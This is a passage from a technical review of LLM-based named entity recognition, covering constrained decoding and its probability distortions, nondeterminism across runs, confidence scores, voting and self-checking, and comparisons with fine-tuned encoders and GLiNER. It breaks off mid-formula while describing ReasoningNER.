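The demonstrations also had to show the markers in use. If the prompt had only a few demonstrations and none contained an entity, GPT-3 could make up its own notation, such as "Japan [Organization Entity] get lucky win".

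GPT-3 also tended to mark things that were not entities of the requested type. For example, it marked Hendrix as a location in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17". Wang and colleagues therefore added a query to verify each extracted entity, which asked, for example, whether the word was a location and required a yes or no answer. The table shows F1 on the full CoNLL-2003 test set.

| Demonstrations for extraction | No verification | Zero-shot verification | Few-shot verification |
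|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| From similar sentences | 84.4 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| With similar entities | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.9 |

Zhan and colleagues list the 90.0 as a zero-shot result, but "zero-shot" here means only that the verification query had no demonstrations. The extraction query always had them, and GPT-3 needed a fine-tuned NER model to find demonstrations with similar entities in the training set. BERT, fine-tuned on the same training set, scored 92.8 without GPT-3.

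GPT-NER's best version in the table also outperforms GuideNER, which prompts with derived rules. It scored 90.9 on CoNLL-2003 and 73.6 on ACE 2005, against GuideNER's 90.3 and 68.6. Huang and colleagues had compared GuideNER with the lower scores GPT-NER got using similar sentences.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding usually starts from a schema, a formal description of the output. For NER, the schema might require a list of objects, each with a name and one of four types. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the general procedure:

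1. A program converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output.
2. Before each new token, the program checks the output so far against the grammar and works out which tokens may come next. At the start of a JSON list, only a token that begins with an opening bracket is valid.
3. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
4. The program masks all the other tokens, which sets their probabilities to zero.
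5. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1.
6. The program picks a token from this new distribution and returns to step 2. The token that ends the output stays blocked until the output is complete.

The new probability of an allowed token is the model's original probability for it divided by the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens.

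Suppose a model is about to write the type of Inter, the football club, and gives "location" a probability of 0.5, "club" 0.3 and "organisation" 0.2. The schema has no "club" type, so the program masks it and divides the other probabilities by 0.7, which raises "location" to 0.71 and "organisation" to 0.29. The output is certain to have an allowed type, but most of the probability from "club" has gone to "location", even though a club is a kind of organisation.

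### What the mask can guarantee

A suitable grammar guarantees valid syntax and allowed types if the tool implements it correctly and the model finishes its answer. It can't guarantee correct boundaries, correct types or a complete list. An answer that gives Inter as a location and "defender Joceyln Angloma" as a person satisfies the schema, and so does an empty list. Masking would have prevented the broken tags that made many of Gemma-3-12B's biomedical answers unusable, but not the answers that repeated the abstract without any tags.

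An ordinary schema also can't ensure that a name occurs in the source text. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) explains that a grammar fixed in advance can't require the output to repeat whatever text the user supplies. A program has to build a new constraint from each text. The logit bias used with GPT-3 in 2022 was a weak version of this idea.

Semin and colleagues built LogitMatch, a strict decoding constraint for JSON lists. At the start of a name, the model may choose any token from the source. After that, it may only continue with the text that follows in the source or close the quotation marks. This made Llama-3.3-70B keep the spaces in "Saint - Gaudens", which it had removed without the constraint. With LogitMatch, Llama's F1 on NER fell from 81.7 to 79.8, while Gemma-4-31B's rose from 88.2 to 89.8 when both versions used occurrence numbers.

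Štulc and Drchal applied the same idea to inline tags. Their program keeps a cursor in the source text. At each step, it allows only tokens that continue the text exactly or form part of a valid tag, and it prevents the output from ending until the model has copied the whole text. The cursor therefore gives the position of every tag, even for a name that occurs several times. The program also allows tokens shorter than those in the input, so a tag can open or close in the middle of an input token.

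The experiments covered six open models and six datasets, two of them for NER. Out of 255,312 constrained outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the source, all because the model never finished its reasoning or ran out of tokens. In comparable runs without the constraint, 34.6% of outputs differed from the source. The table shows F1 on CoNLL-2003, calculated from overlapping characters. The JSON format in the last column gives each name with a few surrounding words so that a program can find it in the text.

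| Model | Tags, no constraint | Tags, constrained | JSON with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11.3 | 56.4 | 71.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 59.8 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.4 | 84.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 83.0 | 80.4 | 87.4 |

The constraint greatly helped the models that copied badly, but unconstrained JSON did better for all three models tested with it. Štulc and Drchal suggest that copying the whole text makes the model decide at every possible entity whether to open a tag, and that it opens too many. On CoNLL-2003, 12.8% of the spans from constrained tagging had the right type but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for JSON. Even when constrained tagging got an organisation's boundaries right, it labelled the organisation as a location 31.7% of the time.

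The method has to change the token scores at every step, so it doesn't work with a commercial service that returns only text.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask allows any token that could lead to a valid output, even if the model would almost never produce a valid output after it. This can make a wrong answer much more likely.

Suppose a model must extract Ekeus's employer from the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus took a United flight to Baghdad", and a mask limits the answer to strings in that sentence. The model identifies the right employer but often spells out its name. It starts with "United" with probability 0.6 and "U.N." with probability 0.4, and the mask allows both because both occur in the text. But the model gives "Nations" a probability of 0.9 after "United", and "United Nations" is not in the sentence. Valid endings therefore have a probability of only 0.1 after "United",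 compared with 0.9 after "U.N."

Without a mask, the probability of each kind of valid answer is

"United": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

"U.N.": 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Valid answers therefore have a total probability of 0.42, and "U.N." accounts for about 86% of that (0.36 / 0.42). Step-by-step masking still picks "United" 60% of the time, then blocks "Nations", which leaves only the airline. A program that always takes the most probable token would return the airline every time.

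Avoiding the distortion would require multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model reaches a valid ending after it, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls expected future grammaticality. Computing this chance exactly is normally impossible because it requires considering every possible continuation. The distortion can be even larger than in the example above. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that writes 0s and 1s at random under a grammar that allows only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. All 17 strings should be equally likely, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

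The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes answers without a mask until one is valid. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes this method as unbiased. If each answer has a 42% chance of being valid, it takes 2.4 attempts on average, but a long answer under a strict constraint could take thousands.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses another correction, importance sampling. The model writes several answers with the mask on, and each answer is weighted by the product of its Z values. In the example, "United" gets a weight of 0.1 and "U.N." gets 0.9, which changes the ratio from 60:40 to the correct 6:36.

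A developer can also train the model to work under a grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks, including CoNLL, when the program always took the most probable allowed token. The training needed no labelled answers, but it changed the model's weights, so it goes beyond prompting.

The distortion is small when the model would nearly always give a valid answer without the mask, so clear instructions and demonstrations in the right format still help when a mask is used. In the example, a demonstration that copies an abbreviation as written might make "U.N." the more likely start.

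### Do schemas raise or lower accuracy?

Geng and colleagues tested six structured-output tools on about 10,000 JSON schemas, most of them from real software. Llama-3.2-1B produced valid output for 90% of simple function-call schemas without constraints and 96% with Guidance, an open-source tool. For hard schemas of 100 to 500 fields, the figures were 13% and 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for all of those. Another tool, XGrammar, allowed invalid output in 38 of the 45 categories of an official test suite. These results are from January 2025, and NER needs only a very simple schema, so most tools should now enforce it reliably.

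Evidence is mixed on whether a fixed output format helps or hurts accuracy. Geng and colleagues found that constraining the output slightly improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three kinds of reasoning problem. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% without a constraint to between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the tool used to enforce it. None of the four tools lowered accuracy on any of the three tasks. The required format put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could still work through the problem.

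*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on a schema with room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema, rather than just asking for JSON in the prompt, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers without enforcement were in broken JSON that a program couldn't use. The share of outputs both correct and usable was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it, so the practical loss was small. One of the three models became more accurate with enforcement.

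A second test by Ray had a far worse result. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries, and 91.5% were right when the prompt merely asked for JSON, but only 48.0% with the schema enforced. Almost every error was a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. All the outputs were valid in both conditions, and a mask that only removes invalid tokens should hardly change the output of a model that already gives valid output. The tool probably enforced something more, such as a particular field order or spacing. The test covered only one small model and one schema, but the result is a good reason to compare accuracy with and without enforcement before relying on it.

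In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including their own company's, on extracting answers into JSON. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right. The scoring was strict, with "United States" marked wrong if the reference had "American" and correct items in the wrong order counted as errors. Still, the gap shows that valid output is weak evidence of correct content.

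They also tried enforcing the schema for three models on 115 meeting transcripts. Invalid outputs scored zero, so we can estimate accuracy among valid outputs by dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid outputs.

| Model | Valid outputs | Correct values | Correct values within valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
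| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many outputs were valid, though for GPT-5.4 it unexpectedly made things worse. Accuracy within the valid outputs stayed almost the same.

The effects on NER were also small. In Semin and colleagues' tests, enforcing a schema on a plain list changed F1 from 81.7 to 82.0 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 79.0 to 77.2 for GPT-5-mini. They noticed that models without an enforced schema sometimes reasoned briefly before giving the list, which could improve the answer. Štulc and Drchal found that adding a schema with XGrammar changed their JSON results by at most 1.8 points in either direction.

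The losses seem to come mainly from schemas that leave no room for reasoning, and small models are more at risk. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint only when it formats the answer. Štulc and Drchal's program does this automatically by masking only after the model finishes reasoning. In their tests, more reasoning raised average F1 by 2.6 to 6.7 points, depending on the model.

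### Turning strings into positions

A user who needs the positions of names still has to match the model's list to the text. An exact search misses names that the model altered and doesn't distinguish between repeated occurrences of a name. Unless it is limited to whole words, it can also find "Iran" inside "Iranian". Fuzzy matching, which accepts small differences, can recover a name with altered spacing, but it could also match "Iran" to "Iraq".

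Asking for a few surrounding words with each name helps identify the right occurrence, but it gives the model more text to copy. In Štulc and Drchal's experiments, 8.5% of the spans (22.4% on legal passages) came with context that did not occur in the source, so the program could not place them. Enforcing a JSON schema didn't help, because a misquoted context is still a valid string.

With inline tags, a program can remove the tags and compare the remaining text with the source. Štulc and Drchal discarded the whole answer if the two differed at all. Semin and colleagues estimated each entity's position from the text before it. If the name was not at that position, their program searched the source and took the nearest match. The table compares the two approaches with constrained tagging for Gemma-4-31B. The second task is to mark errors in essays by English learners. A model can easily correct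 these errors by accident while copying the text.

| Method | NER | Errors in essays |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, any change discards the answer | 84.7 | 36.3 |
| No constraint, program searches for the nearest match | 88.9 | 52.9 |
| Constrained tagging | 88.8 | 50.7 |

The two studies used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. But a tolerant matching program apparently recovered about as much accuracy as constrained decoding, and it works with services that return only text. However, it can match the wrong occurrence without signaling an error.

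Long inputs make both copying and matching harder. When Štulc and Drchal joined 64 sentences into one input, which contained more than 100 entities on average, gpt-oss-20b's F1 on multilingual NER fell from 75.7 to 43.2 with constrained tags and from 80.9 to 23.5 with JSON and context. Splitting a long document into short passages will therefore probably help with either format, as long as each passage keeps enough context to identify the entities.

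## Does the same prompt give the same answer twice, and can errors be caught?

If a user sends the same contract and the same prompt to a hosted model on Monday and on Tuesday, the two lists of parties that come back may differ. Some variation of this kind is deliberate. A decoder can choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

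exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)],

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. As T approaches zero, the top token gets all the probability. A temperature of zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but on most hosted services it doesn't.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's logits depend on a huge number of additions, but a graphics card normally adds in the same order each time, so rounding alone doesn't make the logits vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

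The order changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The user can't see or control this. In the company's test, summarised in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the software added in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but work that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

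A rounding difference changes the top token only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the logits of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart. Gaps that small occurred at 4.3% of all steps. Running the texts alone twice produced no changes.

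Finer rounding makes the output much more consistent. In another comparison with the same model, the top token changed 320 times in bfloat16 (a coarse 16-bit number format), 45 times in the finer float16, and never in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found almost no variation with 32-bit arithmetic across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size.

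Suppose a model is extracting the footballer's name from "French defender Joceyln Angloma", and "defender" and "Joceyln" are almost tied as the first word. The model could give the correct span, "Joceyln Angloma", at one batch size and "defender Joceyln Angloma" at another. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can also change the rest of the answer. If the near-tie is between another name and the end of the list, the change can remove every remaining name.

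Longer answers have more chances to change. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of flipping, a 20-token answer would stay the same 96% of the time and a 300-token answer only 57%. Extraction with inline tags should be steadier than these figures suggest, because a model copying a sentence rarely faces two nearly tied choices for the next token. On school mathematics, where the model writes out its reasoning, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers changed in at least one token when they ran in a batch. Training the model to separate its top two tokens lowered this to 38.1% but reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

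Providers make only weak promises that the same prompt will give the same answer. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google describes its models' output as mostly deterministic, and OpenAI recommends setting a seed, the starting value for random choices, to reduce variation. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware has more control. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues got identical results from Llama-3-8B when they ran it on their own graphics cards without the usual speed optimisations.

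### Repeated runs on extraction tasks

Extraction scores can be very steady. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, used prompts to remove names, dates and other identifiers from 100 hospital notes about children with cancer. The notes contained 5,322 labelled identifiers. The model had to copy each note and replace every identifier with a placeholder such as "[NAME]". Scoring was more lenient than exact match, because an identifier counted as found if its text was gone, even if the placeholder gave the wrong type.

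Over five runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, F1 averaged 91.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation was 0.7 points or less for all three prompts tested. The outputs were often thousands of words long, so small differences in the text evidently had little effect on the overall score.

A more complicated procedure was much less consistent. Palacios and colleagues had Sonnet remove identifiers and then had Claude Opus 4.8 restore anything Sonnet had removed by mistake. On ten of the notes, F1 ranged from 89.0 to 94.2 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 for a single call to Sonnet. Opus restored many words in some runs and few in others, so the number of wrongly removed words ranged from 116 to 327. The service didn't accept a temperature setting for Opus 4.8, so some of this variation may be ordinary random sampling.

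Stability also depends on the model. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) ran several open models three times each on scientific papers. The standard deviation of F1 was below three points in many tests, but MiniMax-M2.5 was substantially less stable than the others.

### A steady score can hide changing entities

Two runs can have nearly the same average score but differ on individual items, because gains and losses cancel out. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. In two runs of the same procedure, it kept 261 and 262 of the 316 relevant records, for a recall of 82.6% and 82.9%. But it kept 14 of those records only in the first run and 15 only in the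 second. Over all 1,131 records, the two runs disagreed on 94, or 8.3%.

Extraction results also vary between runs. In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra filled in 28,257 fields of biomedical records three times. Precision and recall hardly changed, but the answers in 11.6% of the fields changed at least once. For a system that looked up terms in a controlled vocabulary before answering, the figure was 6.5%.

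Fields with a definite answer vary less between runs than those that call for interpretation. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) used DeepSeek to answer the same questions about one paper eight times. The average similarity between answers was 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) extracted legal issues from court judgments at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Two runs agreed at an F1 of 78.3, while two human experts agreed at 88.1. For the citations attached to each issue, agreement was 73.2 between the runs and 97.1 between the experts.

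Yao, Nédellec and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction*, measured agreement on individual relations. They ran four models five times on each of 165 documents about plant diseases, asking for entities and for relations such as which pest causes a disease. The temperature was 0.2, so a little of the variation was deliberate. For every relation that appeared in at least one run, they recorded which of the five runs contained it, and then calculated Fleiss' kappa:

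κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the average share of run pairs that agree on whether a relation is present, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means all runs gave the same relations.

| Model | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.6 | 0.48 |
| Kimi | 55.1 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.4 | 0.26 |

A kappa of 0.52 would result, for example, if the five runs produced ten different relations in total, four of them in every run and six in only one run each (P is 0.76 and Pₑ is about 0.50). This is a lot of variation for a low temperature, but part of it is only wording, because Yao and colleagues counted "Japanese beetle" and its Latin name as different when they calculated kappa but accepted either when they calculated F1.

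Atil and colleagues found an even wider range outside extraction. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Given a few demonstrations, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of one set of logic puzzles but for only 50% of the college mathematics questions. Longer outputs were less stable. All five models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

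### When the model itself changes

A provider can replace or withdraw a hosted model, and then even a deterministic setup will stop giving the old answers. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ran into this problem when auditing an earlier experiment that had asked eight open models on a hosted service to list the rules, conditions and other parts of a prompt. Most of the parts had explicit labels that the model only had to copy, though the task wasn't NER.

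Sarkar measured the overlap between two runs as the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.96 for MiniMax-M2.1, although the MiniMax figure comes from just three prompts. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.76, so a larger model isn't always more consistent. In 72% of the combinations of model and prompt, at least two runs returned different items.

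About ten weeks after the runs, Sarkar checked whether the experiment could be repeated and found that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models. Sarkar could still reanalyse the saved outputs, and doing so weakened the published ranking. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, gpt-oss-120b stayed last 99% of the time, but the top model stayed first only 68% of the time.

A withdrawn model produces an error message, but a provider can also update a model without changing its name. Palacios and colleagues therefore published the dates of their runs and the exact model identifiers. A user can't tell from a single new result whether the model has been updated or the output has just varied between runs. Several runs on the same day show how much variation is normal, and a larger change later suggests another cause. *GardenBench* (2026) applies this idea to general tests by running the same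 prompts every day, for less than $50 a day. For extraction, a small set of labelled documents would be enough, as long as the user compares the individual entities as well as F1. A user who keeps a copy of an open model's weights avoids provider updates altogether.

### What a confidence score can and can't see

An unstable extractor would be easier to use if it came with a reliable warning about which entities were likely to be wrong. The token probabilities are an obvious place to look. In their experiments with inline tags, Zhang and colleagues scored each sentence by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens inside its marked entities, including the tags:

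confidence = (sum of log p(t) over all tokens t in marked entities) / (number of those tokens).

The confidence score left out the other words because they are easy to copy, and including them would have made nearly every sentence look safe. It picked out the less confident half of the sentences for rechecking.

This score cannot detect missed entities. Suppose a model marks only Baghdad in "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". If it gives the tokens of "Baghdad" high probabilities, the sentence gets a high score, even though the model missed two of the three entities. If it marks nothing, the score is undefined because there are no tokens to average. This gap is serious because missed entities were the main weakness of some prompted models, such as Gemma on prion diseases.

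Inline tags partly solve this problem. Before every word, the model assigns some probability to an opening tag, so a program could flag words where that probability was high but the model didn't insert a tag. The program would need a service that reports probabilities for tokens the model didn't choose.

Averaging can also hide a doubtful type. Suppose a marked entity takes up ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the type, with a probability of 0.4. The mean is

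(9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.4) / 10 ≈ −0.10,

which is the same as a probability of about 0.90 for every token. Looking at the type token by itself would reveal the doubt.

Accepting entities automatically requires calibrated scores, so that about 90% of entities scored 0.9 are correct, while ranking sentences for a second look doesn't require exact probabilities. Token probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated, because they measure how likely the model is to write something. A model that strongly associates "Permian" with a place can give "location" a high probability even when the annotation guidelines require "miscellaneous". With a few hundred labelled entities, a user can check calibration by grouping them by score and calculating each group's precision.

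Agreement between runs is another possible signal of accuracy, and it can be measured even when a service returns only text. Yao and colleagues tested whether documents with more consistent answers also had more accurate ones. The correlation was weak for all four models (0.22 to 0.30), and document length may explain part of it, since both consistency and accuracy tended to fall as documents got longer. But they compared whole documents, so a relation that appears in all five runs could still be much more likely to be correct than one that appears in a single run.

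Sarkar found a similar mismatch. Mistral's large model was slightly more consistent than its small one (0.80 against 0.77) but found only 84% of the labelled items, compared with 94% for the small one.

### Asking the model to check its answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the answers directly. They prompted a model with 100 demonstrations for each field of CrossNER, then compared two kinds of follow-up. In self-correction, they used one more prompt to have the model review and revise its own annotations. In the other method, they used three prompts in sequence, the first for spurious entities, the second for missing entities and the third for wrong types. Each of these prompts included examples of that kind of mistake and how to correct it.

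| Field | First answer | Self-correction | Three separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 74.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Literature | 77.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| Music | 83.7 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| Politics | 83.1 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Science | 77.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| Average F1 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 81.9 |

Both methods helped in every field, and the separate checks helped more than twice as much as the other method. The 2.4-point gain is still modest, at about an eighth of the distance from 79.4 to a perfect score. GPT-NER's yes-or-no verification of each entity had brought a similar or smaller gain.

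Checking didn't help with the hospital notes. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several calls or several models, and none had a better F1 than one call with a good prompt. In one arrangement, Sonnet reread its own output for identifiers it had missed. It sometimes rewrote the text as well, and false positives ranged from 532 to 1,524 over three runs. Requiring the second call to return its additions in a structured format removed this problem, but the call found few new identifiers.

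Another setup triggered a new attempt if a checker found at least four wrongly removed items in a note. This never happened, because the errors were spread out at one to three per note. Palacios and colleagues think the extra calls failed because they added no information to what the first call had. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues had more success, since their three checks included new examples of typical errors.

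### Voting, and the errors it leaves

A user can also run the same prompt several times and keep only the entities that appear in most of the answers. How well this works depends on whether the runs make different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20% of its decisions wrong in a single run:

| Errors | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent between runs | 20.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
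| Three-quarters repeat in every run | 20.0% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| All repeat in every run | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Many errors repeat between runs. In the literature-review experiment, the two runs missed 55 and 54 of the relevant records. Both missed the same 40, compared with about 9 expected if the misses had been independent. Having a person check every disagreement would have recovered 29 relevant records, but would not have flagged the 40 that both runs missed.

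Palacios and colleagues tried a majority vote over three runs of their two-step procedure, which took six calls per note. The vote had an F1 score of 89.9, below all three runs, which scored between 90.2 and 90.6. All three had missed the same ambiguous words, so voting couldn't recover them.

Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes than repeated runs of one model. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) compared model assessments of papers with the consensus of human reviewers. Five runs of one model agreed with the reviewers 89.2% of the time at best, while a vote of five different models agreed 93.3%.

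On the hospital notes, a majority vote of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Kimi raised recall only from 98.1% to 98.6%, and precision fell from 84.4% to 83.2%. DeepSeek and Kimi removed more harmless words than Sonnet did, and when both removed a word that Sonnet kept, the vote removed it. Voting therefore probably works best when the models are about equally good. For patient identifiers, the small gain in recall may still be worth the loss of precision.

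A better instruction may fix an error that appears in every run. The first prompt given to Sonnet listed the standard kinds of identifier under US privacy law, and in one run the model missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were specific to the hospital, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Palacios and colleagues added four categories to the prompt, including hospital abbreviations and building names, and the model then caught 48 of the 61.

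Adding the categories lowered average precision from 88.1% to 80.7%, and telling the model what to leave alone, with examples, raised it only to 82.9%. The added categories also lowered MiniMax M2.5's overall recall by 14 points. But some of Sonnet's apparent false positives were correct. The models had removed 414 items that the human annotators hadn't labelled, and an expert who examined 49 of them found that all 49 were real identifiers. The researchers wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so the improvement on new notes would probably be smaller.

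## When is prompting enough, and when is a trained extractor better?

Teams that need extraction can prompt a large model, fine-tune a model on their own labels, download a small model built to accept any entity type, or combine these. The best choice depends mostly on how many labelled sentences they have, how much text they must process, how often their entity types will change, and how serious a mistake would be.

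### Fine-tuned decoders against encoders

In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003 and a plain BERT tagger scored 91.70, but the BERT tagger was the weakest encoder they listed. The table shows the best result for each kind of model on all four of their datasets, along with the best GPT-NER result for prompted GPT-3.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned decoder | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted GPT-3 |
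|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 93.85 | 93.64 | 90.91 |
| OntoNotes (general) | 91.28 | 92.07 | 82.20 |
| ACE 2005 (general, nested) | 88.02 | 90.00 | 73.59 |
| GENIA (biology, nested) | 79.73 | 83.75 | 64.42 |

The decoder's lead on CoNLL-2003 is 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and the encoder scored higher on the other three datasets. The decoders also had more attempts, since each decoder figure is the best result across eight models and five output formats, with one run each.

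The four-point gap on GENIA comes from a single encoder, BERT-MRC. The other three encoders scored between 80.3 and 80.8, about a point above the best decoder. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to the decoders' weaker knowledge of specialised fields, but that explanation doesn't hold generally, because fine-tuned decoders clearly beat BERT on the equally specialised Japanese case reports. The amount of training data per type is a likelier reason. GENIA has nearly 15,000 training sentences for five types, while the Japanese dataset had 1,672 for 113. A large model's pre-training probably helps most when each type has few examples.

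In Han and colleagues' experiments on the Japanese reports, larger fine-tuned decoders did better, but gained little beyond 27 billion parameters. A decoder with 1.8 billion parameters scored 78.0, between the two BERT models. One with 27 billion scored 87.1, less than a point below the best 70-billion-parameter model. Running the decoders with the longest output limit took two to four graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, far more than BERT needs.

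### Small models that accept any type

GLiNER, a small encoder first released in 2023, takes the type names as input, so a user can add a type without labelling more text or training again. Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2026), in *The Million-Label NER*, describe how it works:

1. The encoder reads the type names and the text together, and produces a vector for every type and every word.
2. For each stretch of up to a fixed number of words (12 in their version), a small network combines the vectors of the first and last words into one span vector s.
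3. A second small network adjusts the vector of each type t to give eₜ. The probability that the span has that type is 1 / (1 + exp(−s · eₜ)), which is high when the two vectors point the same way.
4. A program discards everything below a threshold, sorts the rest by probability and accepts them in turn, skipping any span that overlaps one it has already accepted.

GLiNER can return only spans that appear in the text, along with their positions. It also computes a probability for every span it rejects, so a user who wants higher recall can lower the threshold, as with an ordinary tagger.

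The original design slows down as the list of types grows, because the encoder compares every type name with every word. Stepanov and colleagues at the company Knowledgator encode the type names separately so a program can store and reuse the vectors. With 1,024 types, this made the model up to 130 times faster. On a single H100 graphics card, processing one text at a time, their largest version (530 million parameters) handled 3.6 texts a second and their smallest (60 million) handled 24.6.

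With no labelled examples, the largest version scored 66.5 on CoNLL-2003, about the same as GPT-4o's zero-shot score of 67.5. But it scored only 32.5 on OntoNotes, and its average over 19 datasets was 49.7. A version less than half the size had the same average, so enlarging the encoder is no longer an easy way to improve the model.

*Just Pass Twice* (2026) argues that encoders of this size hold less world knowledge than large decoders. It therefore uses a large decoder to classify the tokens, and supplies definitions of the types as well as their names. It also credits definitions with much of the success of OpenBioNER, a biomedical relative of GLiNER, on rare concepts. This fits the trouble that prompted models have when the ordinary meaning of a type name differs from the annotation guidelines. For example, if the guidelines exclude writers from "person", a GLiNER user who enters only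 the type name has not given the model that rule.

Later models extend the approach to other kinds of extraction. GLiNER2 also classifies texts and fills in structured records, and *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) jointly finds entities and the relations between them. GLiREL, one of the systems GLiNER-Relex is compared with, is given the correct entities and only has to name the relations, so its scores are not what a user would get from raw text.

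### Training a model to reason about entities

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained a decoder to explain its choices before it lists the entities. They call it ReasoningNER and built it in three stages:

1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labelled general text and wrote out its reasons. A program dropped answers that were badly formatted or left an entity unexplained, and a second model scored the reasoning of the rest for coherence. Only answers with high scores stayed, about 45,800 in all.
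2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples.
3. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The model wrote several answers for each of 4,703 labelled examples, and training favoured those that beat the group's average.

The reward for an answer was

R = 10 × F1 + S,

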